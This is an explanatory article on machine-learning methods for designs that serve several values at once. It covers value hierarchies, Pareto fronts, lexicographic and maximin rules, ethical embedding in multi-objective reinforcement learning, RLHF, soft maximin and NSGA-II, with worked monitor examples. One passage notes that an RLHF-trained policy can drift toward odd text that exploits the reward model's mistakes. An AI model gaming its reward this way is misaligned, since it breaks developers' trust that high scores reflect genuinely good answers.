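# Machine learning methods for finding designs that satisfy several values at once

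## What does it mean for one design to satisfy several values?

Multi-objective design is the search for something that serves several values at once, such as a medical device that is both safe and private. Machine learning can do much of this search. A design is any candidate the search can return, such as a trained model, a set of rules, a prompt, or a physical object. Before the search, someone has to supply a score for how well each design serves each value, and decide what counts as success when a design that scores better on one value scores worse on another.

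### From a value to a number

Engineers must translate a value such as "animal welfare" into something more concrete before an algorithm can work with it. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a tool for this translation called the values hierarchy. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle that state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and design requirements at the bottom that are specific enough to build to.

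In *Engineering Ethics*, van den Hoven lays out the stock example, a hen house, as a tree. The value at the top is animal welfare, one norm under it is enough living space, and one requirement under that norm is at least 450 cm² of floor per hen. Other requirements in the tree are 10 cm of feeding trough per bird, a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area, a floor that slopes by no more than 14%, and laying nests, litter and perches. Reading up the tree gives the reason for each item. For example, the 450 cm² is required for the sake of living space, which is itself required for the sake of the hens' welfare.

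More than one figure can fit the same value and norm. A rule on EUR-Lex, the European Union's online database of law, set the minimum for one type of cage at 550 cm² per hen from January 2003, which also fits both.

The bottom line of the tree also combines a value score with a limit on that score. Floor area per hen is the value score, a number that stands for how well a design serves a value. The 450 is the limit, which optimisation theorists call a constraint. A builder could drop the limit and treat floor area as an objective instead, a score to make as high as possible.

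Someone also has to decide what the value means before anyone can measure it. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report on a lecture by van de Poel, raises the question of whether a different idea of animal welfare would have led to different norms, and proposes a fourth level in the tree for defining the value. In van de Poel's example of a health app, the app should collect as little personal data as possible if privacy means secrecy. If privacy means control, the app may collect more, but it needs an interface where users decide who sees what. A design could score well under one definition and badly under the other, which is one reason to doubt that a score ever fully represents the value it is meant to measure.

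### Four monitors

Suppose a care service wants a monitor for older people who live alone, and cares about privacy and safety. It can choose from four designs. Their scores, out of ten, are invented for illustration.

| Design | How it might work | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A help button and no sensors | 9 | 1 |
| B | Motion sensors that raise an alarm after a long stillness | 4 | 4 |
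| C | Cameras in every room, with staff watching day and night | 1 | 9 |
| D | An older sensor kit that misses more falls and stores more data | 3 | 3 |

Design B scores 4 on both privacy and safety, while design D scores 3 on both, so nobody who cares only about these two values has a reason to pick D. B dominates D, meaning it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one.

In the other pairs, neither design dominates. A beats B on privacy but loses to it on safety, and the same is true of A and C, and of B and C. A doesn't dominate even D, because D is safer. No available design dominates A, B or C, so all three are Pareto-optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Their scores, (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9), form the Pareto front. Along the front, any gain on one value comes with a loss on the other. The front narrows the choice to three monitors, but choosing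 among them takes a further judgement about the values.

Suppose the service sets a limit on each value and rejects any monitor that scores below 3 on either. A fails on safety and C fails on privacy. The feasible set, which contains every available design that meets all the limits, is therefore B and D.

Feasibility and Pareto optimality are different properties. In the table, D is feasible, but B dominates it. A and C are Pareto-optimal but infeasible, and only B is both feasible and Pareto-optimal. A search that stops at the first design to meet the limits might therefore return D, even though B is a better monitor.

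The feasible set also depends heavily on the limits. With a minimum of 4 on both values, the set contains only B, and with a minimum of 5 it is empty.

### Good enough, and best

"Satisfying several values" can thus mean two things, which van de Poel labels "good enough" and "only the best" in lecture slides also titled *Design for values*. Looking for a good-enough design means setting a threshold for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. The drawbacks, according to the slides, are that someone has to justify the thresholds and that several designs, or none, may meet them. Looking for the best design means making the scores as high as possible. That is enough to guide the choice when there is one value, but not when there are two, because A has the highest privacy score and C has the highest safety score.

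A design that ranks first on every value would be the clear choice, but such designs are rare, partly because of simple probability. Suppose there are *n* designs and *k* values, and a design's rank on one value is independent of its ranks on the others. Any given design ranks first on all *k* values with probability (1/*n*)^*k*, so the chance that one of the *n* designs does is *n* × (1/*n*)^*k*, or 1/*n*^(*k*−1). That is one in four for four designs and two values, and one in ten thousand for a hundred designs and three values.

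In practice, a design's scores on different values are seldom independent. A change sometimes improves two scores at once, as when a better sensor both catches more falls and stores less data, but often it improves one and worsens another. Van de Poel gives the example of a car's weight. A lighter car uses less energy over the same distance, which is good for sustainability, but cutting weight makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes.

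Ishmaev, Vermaas and colleagues (2021), in *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts*, say that two values conflict when one option is best by the first value, another is best by the second, and nobody can choose both. They add that conflicts in the meaning of two values are fairly rare. In engineering, most conflicts come from what the values imply in practice. For example, a seat belt is safe and inconvenient, although the concept of safety doesn't rule out convenience.

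By that definition, the four monitors present a conflict whatever the limits are. Yet with a floor of 3, B meets every demand the care service has made. Privacy and safety therefore conflict here if the service wants as much of each as possible, but not if it only wants enough of each.

### New options can remove a conflict

If most conflicts are practical, they depend on which options are available. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel, 2011) bases an argument on this, starting from the economist Timur Kuran's definition of "moral overload". A person faces a set of options and holds several values, each with a threshold that an option must reach. If no option reaches every threshold (in optimisation terms, if the feasible set is empty), the person is in moral overload and has to violate some value whatever they choose.

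When values conflict, the usual response is to weigh them and decide which should give way. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that this is sometimes all anyone can do, but they point to the "cannot" in the standard description of a dilemma: I ought to do one thing, I ought to do another, and I cannot do both. It usually means that no available option achieves both, seldom that doing both is logically impossible, and the available options can change. They borrow a principle from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, that people ought to act so that whenever they ought to do X and ought to do Y, they can do both. Under this principle, if present technology rules out meeting two obligations together and a better technology would allow it, people ought to look for the better technology.

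Their most everyday example is a parent whose new neighbours have invited them to a party on a night with no babysitter. In ancient Greece, the parent would have had to let somebody down. With a baby phone, the parent can go to the party and still listen for the child. Their example of smart security cameras is closer to the home-care monitor. The cameras' architecture restricts the flow of personal data while keeping the surveillance useful.

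None of the care service's existing designs met the floor of 5 on both values. If someone invents a camera that analyses its images inside the device and sends out only an alarm when a person falls, and it scores (6,6), the feasible set has one member again. The new monitor dominates B and D, while A and C stay on the front. An invention scoring (4.5,4.5) would still miss the floor, but by half a point on each value, compared with a full point for B. Van den Hoven and colleagues count that as progress too, since it reduces the degree of overload.

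The argument's strength depends on Marcus's principle, and the case for that principle rests on what philosophers call moral residue, the idea that even a person who chooses well in a dilemma leaves some duty unmet. The regret that follows is a motive to arrange things better next time. Readers who think a justified trade-off leaves no duty unmet will see less of an obligation to innovate, though perhaps still a good reason to do so.

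The paper acknowledges that an innovation can raise one score and lower another. Farming advances increased the grain that many Western countries harvest per hectare but reduced the grain they get per unit of energy. An innovation can also introduce a value that nobody was scoring. Nuclear power cuts greenhouse emissions and supplies reliable energy, but its waste raises a question of justice towards people thousands of years from now. A new design may therefore look like an improvement only because the comparison leaves out a relevant value. For this reason, the paper limits its claim to innovations that improve matters on every relevant value. It gives no measurements for its examples and says that whether precision weapons work as promised has to be established independently, a caution that also applies to the cameras.

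The set of options can shrink as well as grow. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* applies the idea of moral overload to governments that had to trace infected people while respecting their privacy, and notes that earlier decisions, such as cuts to health budgets, had made such dilemmas more likely. Other options never enter the set. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports that someone in the audience at the hen-house lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his method does not cover it. An optimiser has the same limitation, because it can only rank designs in the search space that someone has defined.

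### Policies, rewards and human feedback

Many of the designs that machine learning searches over are policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. For example, if a monitor detects no movement in the bathroom for twenty minutes, its policy might give probability 0.9 to ringing the carer and 0.1 to waiting.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The goal is to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

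With several values, the reward and the return each become a list with one entry per value. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are written as (privacy, safety), a policy that earns (0,1) and then (1,0) has a return of (0,1) + 0.9 × (1,0) = (0.9,1). A policy that earns (1,0) twice has a return of (1.9,0). Neither dominates the other. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, such lists don't give a complete ranking of policies. To get one, researchers add a utility function, which turns the list into a single number.

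A language model is a policy too. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn the reward from people. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. In the usual formula, if the two scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and two points give 0.88. Developers can train a cost model the same way from judgements about which answer is more harmful.

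Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the step that follows: the language model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Left unchecked, this tends to go wrong. The reward model is only reliable on text similar to what the annotators compared, and a policy under pressure to score well can drift towards odd text that earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before RLHF began. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

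average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where the developers choose β.

For example, suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the first answer. With β = 1, that policy gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.5 from matching the reference model. The best total, 0.62, comes from giving the first answer with probability 0.73. With β = 0.2, the best probability rises to 0.99.

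## Should a value be a limit, an objective or a first priority?

Three monitors in the care service's table are on the Pareto front, but the service can buy only one. It needs a decision rule, which is a way to choose a design from the scores. Four rules are common. In the formulas below, *P*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) are the privacy and safety scores of design *x*. With privacy first, the scores are (9,1) for A, (4,4) for B, (1,9) for C and (3,3) for D.

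| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise 0.6 × *P*(*x*) + 0.4 × *S*(*x*) | A |
| Limit | Maximise *P*(*x*) among designs with *S*(*x*) ≥ 3 | B |
| Strict priority | Maximise *S*(*x*), and use *P*(*x*) only to break ties | C |
| Best worst score | Maximise the smaller of *P*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) | B |

### What each rule assumes about trading values

Under the weighted sum, A gets 5.8, C gets 4.2, B gets 4.0 and D gets 3.0. The weights make one point of safety worth two thirds of a point of privacy, whether the resident is already well protected or in serious danger. Enough privacy can therefore make up for any loss of safety, which is why A, a help button with a safety score of 1, ranks first. If the privacy weight drops below 0.5, C ranks first. B cannot rank first under any weights, because it lies below the straight line between A and C.

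A minimum safety score of 3 rules out any design that scores lower, however much privacy it offers, and gives no credit for safety above 3. Such a limit suits a value with a natural minimum, such as a legal standard. It is harder to defend when the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since raising it from 4 to 4.1 changes the choice from B to C, and the resident loses three points of privacy.

Strict priority goes further by treating even a tiny loss of safety as worse than any loss of privacy. Researchers call it lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. Suppose a new monitor scores 9 on privacy and 8 on safety. It dominates A, B and D, and most people would probably prefer it to C, but strict priority still selects C for its one extra point of safety. Exact ties are rare when scores are finely measured, so the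 second value hardly ever affects the choice.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds some slack to the rule. The procedure starts with every policy, keeps those whose score on the first value is within ε₁ of the best achievable, then keeps those within ε₂ of the best remaining score on the second value, and so on. With a slack of 1 on safety, the new monitor is kept in the first step and scores highest in the second.

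Slack resembles a limit, but its effect depends on which other options are available. With the original four monitors and a slack of 5, B and C qualify, and the service chooses B for its better privacy. If C is no longer sold, the best safety score falls to 4, so A, B and D are all within 5 points of it, and the service chooses A. Losing a monitor that the service would not have bought changes its choice from B to A. A fixed limit of 4 would select B in both cases.

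The last rule, best worst score, is also called maximin. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. Maximin judges a design by its lowest-scoring value, so raising safety doesn't help while privacy is lower. Because the rule compares privacy scores with safety scores, both must use the same scale. If the service scored safety out of 100, A would become (9,10) and would win with a worst score of 9, although the monitors hadn't changed. Rescaling can also change the winner under a weighted sum, but dividing the safety weight by ten corrects for this. Limits and strict priorities need no common scale because they compare safety only with safety and privacy only with privacy.

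Scores from rival ethical theories may have no common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) argues that each theory should then influence the outcome in proportion to its credence (how likely one thinks it is to be correct), regardless of how large its rewards are.

### Turning a first priority into a weight

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so it cannot follow a strict priority directly. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method called ethical embedding. The method looks for the smallest weight on a moral value at which an ordinary learner, maximising the weighted sum, behaves as if the moral value came first.

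Suppose that safety is the moral value, and fix the weight on privacy at 1. With a weight of *w* on safety, C's total is 1 + 9*w* and A's is 9 + *w*, so C beats A once *w* is above 1. C beats B once *w* is above 0.6, and D sooner still. Any safety weight above 1 therefore selects C, just as strict priority does. In general, *w* has to exceed

(*P*(*x*) − *P*(C)) / (*S*(C) − *S*(*x*))

for every other design *x*. This ratio is the privacy that the service would gain for each point of safety it gave up.

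Checking every policy this way would take far too long in most problems, so the method first computes the convex hull, here the set of policies that win under at least one choice of positive weights. It then takes the two policies on the hull with the highest moral scores and solves for the weight at which they tie. In the monitor table, the hull contains only A and C. B is the second-safest monitor, but comparing C with B would give a weight of 0.6, which is too low because A still beats C by 9.7 to 7.3 at a weight of 0.7.

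Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried the method on a small simulation in which an agent walking to its destination finds rubbish in the way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The ordinary reward is 20 at the destination and −1 for each step elsewhere. The moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. The hull has three policies:

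| Policy | Ordinary return | Moral return | Moral weights at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Never hits the other agent, but doesn't always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Moving from the second policy to the third lowers ordinary return by 0.84 and raises moral return by 0.12, so the third policy scores higher only if the weight on moral return is above 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. The researchers set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The agent's returns settled at those of the third policy within 1,500 episodes. With a weight of 5, the agent would have learned to throw rubbish at people, even though that weight counts moral return five times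 as heavily as ordinary return.

The proof assumes that an ethical policy exists, one that breaks no moral norm and also earns as much moral praise as possible. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not address genuine moral dilemmas. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which adapts the method to a single reward for following norms, restates the guarantee under the same assumption.

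The weight also depends on which options are available. If the monitor scoring (9,8) comes on the market, its ratio is (9 − 1) / (9 − 8) = 8, so a safety weight of 1.1 no longer selects C. Anyone who wants the learner to keep safety a strict priority has to recompute the weight.

### Ranking several values

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend ethical embedding to a ranked list of values. Their example is a simulated car with three values: safety, comfort and achievement, meaning the car's own goal of reaching its destination. They report that the car learns different behaviour under different rankings.

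An earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, proves that for any ranking of the values, there are positive weights such that every policy with the highest weighted sum is also best under the ranking. The proof starts with two values and extends to more by using suitable weights to combine the lower-ranked values into a single score, then giving the top value a weight large enough to override that score. A linear program, a standard optimisation over linear formulas, then finds small weights that work, with the weight on achievement fixed at 1.

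The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that don't change over time. Finiteness keeps the ratio from growing without bound. Suppose instead that monitors came in a continuous range, and that giving up *t* points of safety from C gained √*t* points of privacy. Giving up 0.01 would gain 0.1, a ratio of 10, and giving up 0.0001 would gain 0.01, a ratio of 100. The ratio would keep growing as *t* shrank, so no finite weight would be enough.

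The 2023 paper also requires a complete ranking in which achievement doesn't come first, on the principle that the end doesn't justify the means. It defines an ethical policy as the best one available under the ranking, so it no longer has to assume that a fully compliant policy exists. The guarantee therefore covers more cases but is weaker, because if every route endangers a pedestrian, a policy that endangers one can still count as ethical. The guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, so a learner that stops short of the optimum may not follow the ranking.

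In the 2023 car test, the car moves on a small grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy squares. It earns 14 on achievement for arriving and loses 1 for each other step. It also loses 10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for hitting a bump. The hull contains 14 policies. When safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third, the best policy scores 6 on achievement with no penalties. A policy that optimizes only achievement scores 10 but collects 27.5 points of penalties across the other two values. The linear program set the weights at 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, both below the weight on achievement, even though both values rank above it. The weights depend on the size of the rewards and the available options, so they don't measure how much each value matters.

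The method's running time grows quickly with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed it on artificial grid worlds with one dimension for each value. With seven squares per dimension, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Computing the hull took almost all of that time.

### A softer penalty for low scores

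Strict priority and best worst score both ignore some improvements completely, and a limit makes the choice jump at a threshold. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, look for something in between. They pass each score through a curve that punishes losses heavily and rewards gains modestly, and then add up the results. Their best-performing curve is

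*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above 0, and 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise.

A score of 3 becomes 1.39, while a score of −3 becomes −19.1, so a large loss on one value is very hard to offset with a gain on another.

The curve needs a zero point that separates good scores from bad ones. Suppose the care service chooses 3 and subtracts it from every score. A becomes (6,−2), which gives 1.95 − 6.39 = −4.44, and C gets the same total. D gets 0 and B gets 1.39, so B wins. Unlike the best-worst-score rule, this rule allows a small loss on one value in return for a large gain on another. A monitor scoring (3.5,9) would total 2.35 and beat B, even though its privacy score is lower.

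The rule's best results come from a task called BreakableBottles. An agent has to deliver two bottles from one end of a single row of squares to the other. Carrying both at once is faster, but the agent then has a 10% chance at each square of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks. The agent receives a task score, which gives 25 points per bottle delivered and subtracts one point per step, and a second score that penalises bottles on the ground. The researchers judged the agent on a third score that it never received, the task score minus 50 for each bottle left on the ground.

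They compared the soft rule with a thresholded rule that Peter Vamplew's group had published in 2021, which first brings the impact score up to a set level and only then maximises the task score. Across 100 repetitions of 5,000 learning episodes, the soft rule averaged 6.54 on the hidden score, the thresholded rule 1.81 and a plain sum of the two scores 1.48. In some repetitions, the thresholded agent stalled at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around episode 4,000. The two rules performed equally well by the end of training, so the soft rule's advantage was making fewer mistakes along the way. That advantage matters much more for a system that learns with real bottles than for one that learns in a simulator.

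The soft rule did slightly better than the thresholded rule on two of the other tasks, but on Sokoban, where the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner, it averaged −10.29 against the thresholded rule's 10.76. The soft rule is also sensitive to the scale of the impact score. When the researchers multiplied that score by 100 in BreakableBottles, the soft rule's performance fell to −3.49, below the thresholded rule's −0.48.

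An earlier version of the work, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, reported a smaller lead on BreakableBottles, 5.57 against 2.55. It also reported the soft rule slightly ahead on Sokoban, 11.06 against 10.91. Because the Sokoban result reversed between the two versions, it is weak evidence about which rule is better in general.

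The better argument for the soft rule comes from Smith and colleagues, who point out that with dozens of values, almost any action makes at least one of them worse. An agent that considers only the worst score may then always choose to do nothing. A task with five squares and two values can't test whether the soft rule avoids this. The largest test in the 2022 paper is a foraging task with three values (food, drink and gold). There the soft rule collected more gold than an earlier exponential rule and did only slightly worse on the other two values.

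### Choosing before the search or after it

So far the care service has applied its rule to a finished table of designs. In machine learning, a search usually has to find the designs first. The service could state its priorities beforehand and use them to guide the search, or it could ask for the whole front and choose from that.

In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, the philosopher Heather Champion (2025) separates the question of when the decision-maker states a preference from the question of whether priorities guide the search itself. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. An engineer can run a search repeatedly under a limit, moving the limit a little each time, to map a front from which someone chooses later. Or a program can map the front without any priorities and then automatically pick the design that fits a preference stated at the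 start.

Her main argument is about guided and unguided searches. She holds that both reliably find Pareto-optimal designs, so the goal of finding such designs doesn't settle which to use. The choice depends on other considerations:

- **Precision.** Unguided searches tend to give a denser and more even map of the front. Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced designs, and an engineer who sets limits needs to know roughly where the front lies. If the limits are too tight, the search finds nothing.
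- **Computing cost.** A guided search is the cheaper way to find one design. An unguided search is the cheaper way to find many.
- **Adaptability.** When new data arrive, an unguided search can compare new designs with those it already holds, while a guided one may have to start its whole series of runs again.

Champion's evidence comes mainly from an experiment by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, published in 2022. They trained models to predict people's salaries accurately while reducing the difference in predictions between groups. Their unguided method follows a direction that improves both scores until no such direction remains. They ran the guided method repeatedly, maximising accuracy under a different fairness limit each time. The unguided method found better designs along parts of the front when the groups were men and women, but the guided method did so when the groups were racial.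 Across 40 datasets, the guided method was slightly ahead on a measure of dominance, but the two fronts were close.

All of those were convex problems, in which any design that can't be improved by small changes is also the best overall. On non-convex problems, the guided method didn't give Liu and Vicente fronts good enough to compare. Champion reports this in a footnote and says the type of problem might favour one kind of search, but she thinks settling this would take a much wider study.

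The caveat is important because training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so the evidence that the two kinds of search perform equally well comes from simpler models than most of those now in use. The evidence also doesn't show that unguided searches are reliable on harder problems, where they can stop at a design that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Comparing the designs found so far removes those that another one dominates, but it can't reveal a design that the search never reached.

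A search can also find a Pareto-optimal design without finding the one that somebody wants. On the monitor table, a search guided by a weighted sum always returns a Pareto-optimal design, as Champion says it should, but never returns B. A search guided by a safety limit of 3 finds B at once. "Guided" covers methods that can reach very different parts of the front, and for a service that wants B, this difference matters more than how much computation they need.

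Champion suggests that people with clear requirements have good reason to state them first, while people who can't specify their preferences can learn from seeing the front. They can look for a "knee", a design from which a small gain on one value means a large loss on another. The camera that scores (6,6) would be a knee between A and C, since gaining three points on either value means losing five on the other.

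Seeing the front can also help people who thought their requirements were clear. If the care service demands a safety score of at least 5, a guided search returns C, with a privacy score of 1. The service never learns that accepting a safety score one point lower would have raised privacy to 4. Someone who believes safety should never be traded will see no use in that information, and may reasonably worry that it will tempt others to lower the standard.

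Ethical embedding combines the two approaches. The designer ranks the values in advance, but the algorithm still computes the hull before it applies the ranking, which is why seven values take hours. If the designer later changes the ranking, however, the algorithm repeats only the last two steps, which took at most a few hundredths of a second in the grid-world tests.

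## How do algorithms find the best trade-offs?

Most problems have too many designs to list in a table, so a program has to try some of them and use their scores to decide what to try next. How it does this depends on what the engineer knows. Evolutionary search needs only a way to score each design. Exact search needs a complete model of what every action leads to, and gradient search needs a measure of how each score responds to a small change in the design.

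### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of designs, makes altered copies of them and discards the worst. When designs must satisfy several values, the usual choice is NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) still describes it as the best-known and most frequently used algorithm in its field.

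Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, set out the steps:

1. Start with *N* random designs.
2. Make *N* new ones by swapping parts between pairs of designs (crossover) and changing some details at random (mutation). If a design is a string of *n* yes-or-no settings, crossover might swap the first few settings of two designs, and mutation might flip each setting with probability 1/*n*.
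3. Pool the old and new designs and sort them by dominance. The undominated designs form the first group. With those set aside, the undominated designs among the rest form the second group, and so on.
4. Fill the *N* places in the next population one group at a time. If a group is too big for the places left, keep the members with the most space around them.
5. Go back to step 2.

The measure of space in step 4 is called crowding distance. For each value, the algorithm sorts the group by score, takes the gap between the scores of a design's two neighbours and divides it by the group's range. It then adds up the results across all the values. A design at either end of a range gets an infinite distance, so the algorithm favours keeping it.

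Suppose the population is the four monitors, and crossover and mutation produce four more: E (8,2), F (7,3), G (2,8) and H (2,2). B dominates D, and D dominates H, so the first group contains the other six. The next population has room for only four of them.

| Design | Scores | Privacy gap | Safety gap | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9,1) | end | end | infinite |
| C | (1,9) | end | end | infinite |
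| B | (4,4) | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1.25 |
| G | (2,8) | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1.00 |
| F | (7,3) | 4/8 | 2/8 | 0.75 |
| E | (8,2) | 2/8 | 2/8 | 0.50 |

The next population is A, B, C and G. B survives even though no weighted sum would select it. The algorithm drops E and F because they are close to each other and to A, but losing both leaves no design between A and B. A later variant removes one design at a time and recomputes the distances after each removal. Once E was removed, F's distance would rise to 1.00, equal to G's, and the algorithm would pick at random which of the two to keep.

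### Measuring a front

Two algorithms may return different fronts, one better in the middle and the other better at the ends. Researchers usually compare them by hypervolume. They pick a reference point with poor scores on every value. The hypervolume of a set of designs is the size of the region containing every combination of scores above the reference point that at least one design matches or beats on every value. With two values, the hypervolume is an area.

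For the original monitors and a reference point of (0,0), the area is 26. C reaches a safety score of 9 for privacy levels from 0 to 1, which adds 9. B reaches 4 for levels from 1 to 4, which adds 12, and A reaches 1 for levels from 4 to 9, which adds 5. D adds nothing, because B already covers its area. The camera that scores (6,6) would raise the total to 42.

The choice of reference point affects how much extreme designs contribute to the hypervolume. With the reference point at (0,0), removing A reduces the hypervolume by 5 and removing B reduces it by 9. Moving the reference point to (−10,−10) increases the loss from removing A to 55 but leaves the loss from removing B at 9. A researcher who chooses a distant reference point can therefore favour algorithms that find extreme designs, perhaps without meaning to.

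### Tax rules for a simulated society

In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) used NSGA-II and three other evolutionary algorithms to design tax rules for 200 simulated citizens. The citizens start with random amounts of wealth and fall into five groups of equal size, from poorest to richest. The government collects taxes, fines the evaders it catches, adds 5% to the money raised and shares out the total.

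A design consists of twelve numbers: a tax rate and a share of the payout for each of the five groups, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine. The government and every group except the second-poorest have one value each.

| Value | Held by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Government | 1 minus twice the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth |
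| Fairness | Middle group | How likely evaders are to end up in the poorest group |
| Wealth | Richest group | The group's share of all wealth |
| Gain | Second-richest group | The group's increase in wealth, as a share of the payout |
| Low tax | Poorest group | 1 minus the group's tax rate |

One scenario used only equality and fairness, and the other used all five values. Riad and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times for 500 generations, with a population of up to 100 designs for two values and 210 for five. They used the worst scores any algorithm found as the reference point. The mean hypervolumes below can be compared only within a column.

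| Algorithm | Two values | Five values |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.322 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.343 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.386 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 0.378 |

NSGA-II had the highest mean with two values and the lowest with five. Its lead with two values was statistically significant only over MOMBI2, which mostly returned dominated designs. MOMBI2 did better with five values, where it was statistically tied with MOEA/DD. On a second measure, based on distance to the best front found across all runs, MOEA/DD was clearly first with five values and NSGA-II was again last.

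The two-value scenario was an easy test in one respect, because its values hardly conflict. The most equal design scored 0.999996 on equality and 4.43 on fairness, while the fairest scored 0.999925 and 7. Giving up less than 0.0001 of equality was enough to get the top fairness score. Riad and colleagues explain that evaders are so few that making them poor barely affects overall equality. (The fairness formula in the paper cannot exceed 1 if it uses a probability, as the description suggests, so the reported scores must be on some other scale.)

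With five values, the conflicts are severe. Under the most equal design, the richest fifth of citizens hold 20% of the wealth. Under the design that is best for the richest group, they hold 99.9%, and the poorest group pays tax at 98%. Both designs are on the Pareto front, the second because no design the algorithms found gives the richest group more. Searching for Pareto-optimal designs doesn't determine whether a value should be served, or how far.

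### Why NSGA-II struggles with more values

Zheng and Doerr trace much of NSGA-II's difficulty to crowding distance. They give an example with four values, each scored from 0 to 200, and five designs that score (100, 100, 100, 100), (99, 101, 0, 200), (101, 99, 0, 200), (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99). The first design is far from the others, each of which scores 0 on one value and 200 on another. But crowding distance is calculated one value at a time, and on every value the first design's neighbours score 99 and 101. Its crowding distance is therefore only 4 × 2/101, or 0.08, which is the lowest of the five, so the algorithm would discard the most isolated design first.

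This can't happen with two values, because sorting undominated designs from best to worst on one value also sorts them from worst to best on the other. Designs that are neighbours on one value are therefore neighbours on both.

Zheng and Doerr studied NSGA-II on a simple benchmark where every design is Pareto-optimal. They prove that it finds the full front quickly for two values if its population is at least four times the size of the front. For three or more values, they prove that it needs exponential time even with a large population, and that it misses a constant fraction of the front until then. They think NSGA-II is likely to have the same difficulty on many other problems. The tax results fit that prediction, although Riad and colleagues did not test what caused the reversal.

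Several replacements for crowding distance exist. NSGA-III uses a set of reference points spread across the front, and SMS-EMOA keeps the designs that contribute the most hypervolume. In 2022, Zheng and Doerr noted that practitioners had adopted the alternatives far less widely than the original NSGA-II. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) modifies the crowding distance and leaves the rest of NSGA-II unchanged.

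### How the front grows

A second problem is that dominance eliminates fewer designs as the number of values rises. A better measure of crowding can't fix this. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) note in *From Gaussian to stable and back* that if scores are random and independent, one given design beats another on all *d* values with probability 1/2^*d*. That is one in four for two values and one in 32 for five.

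Suppose 1,000 designs have random scores for privacy and safety, and are sorted from most to least private. The tenth design is undominated only if it is the safest of the first ten, which has a probability of 1/10. Likewise, the nth design has a 1/n probability of being undominated, so the expected number of undominated designs is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

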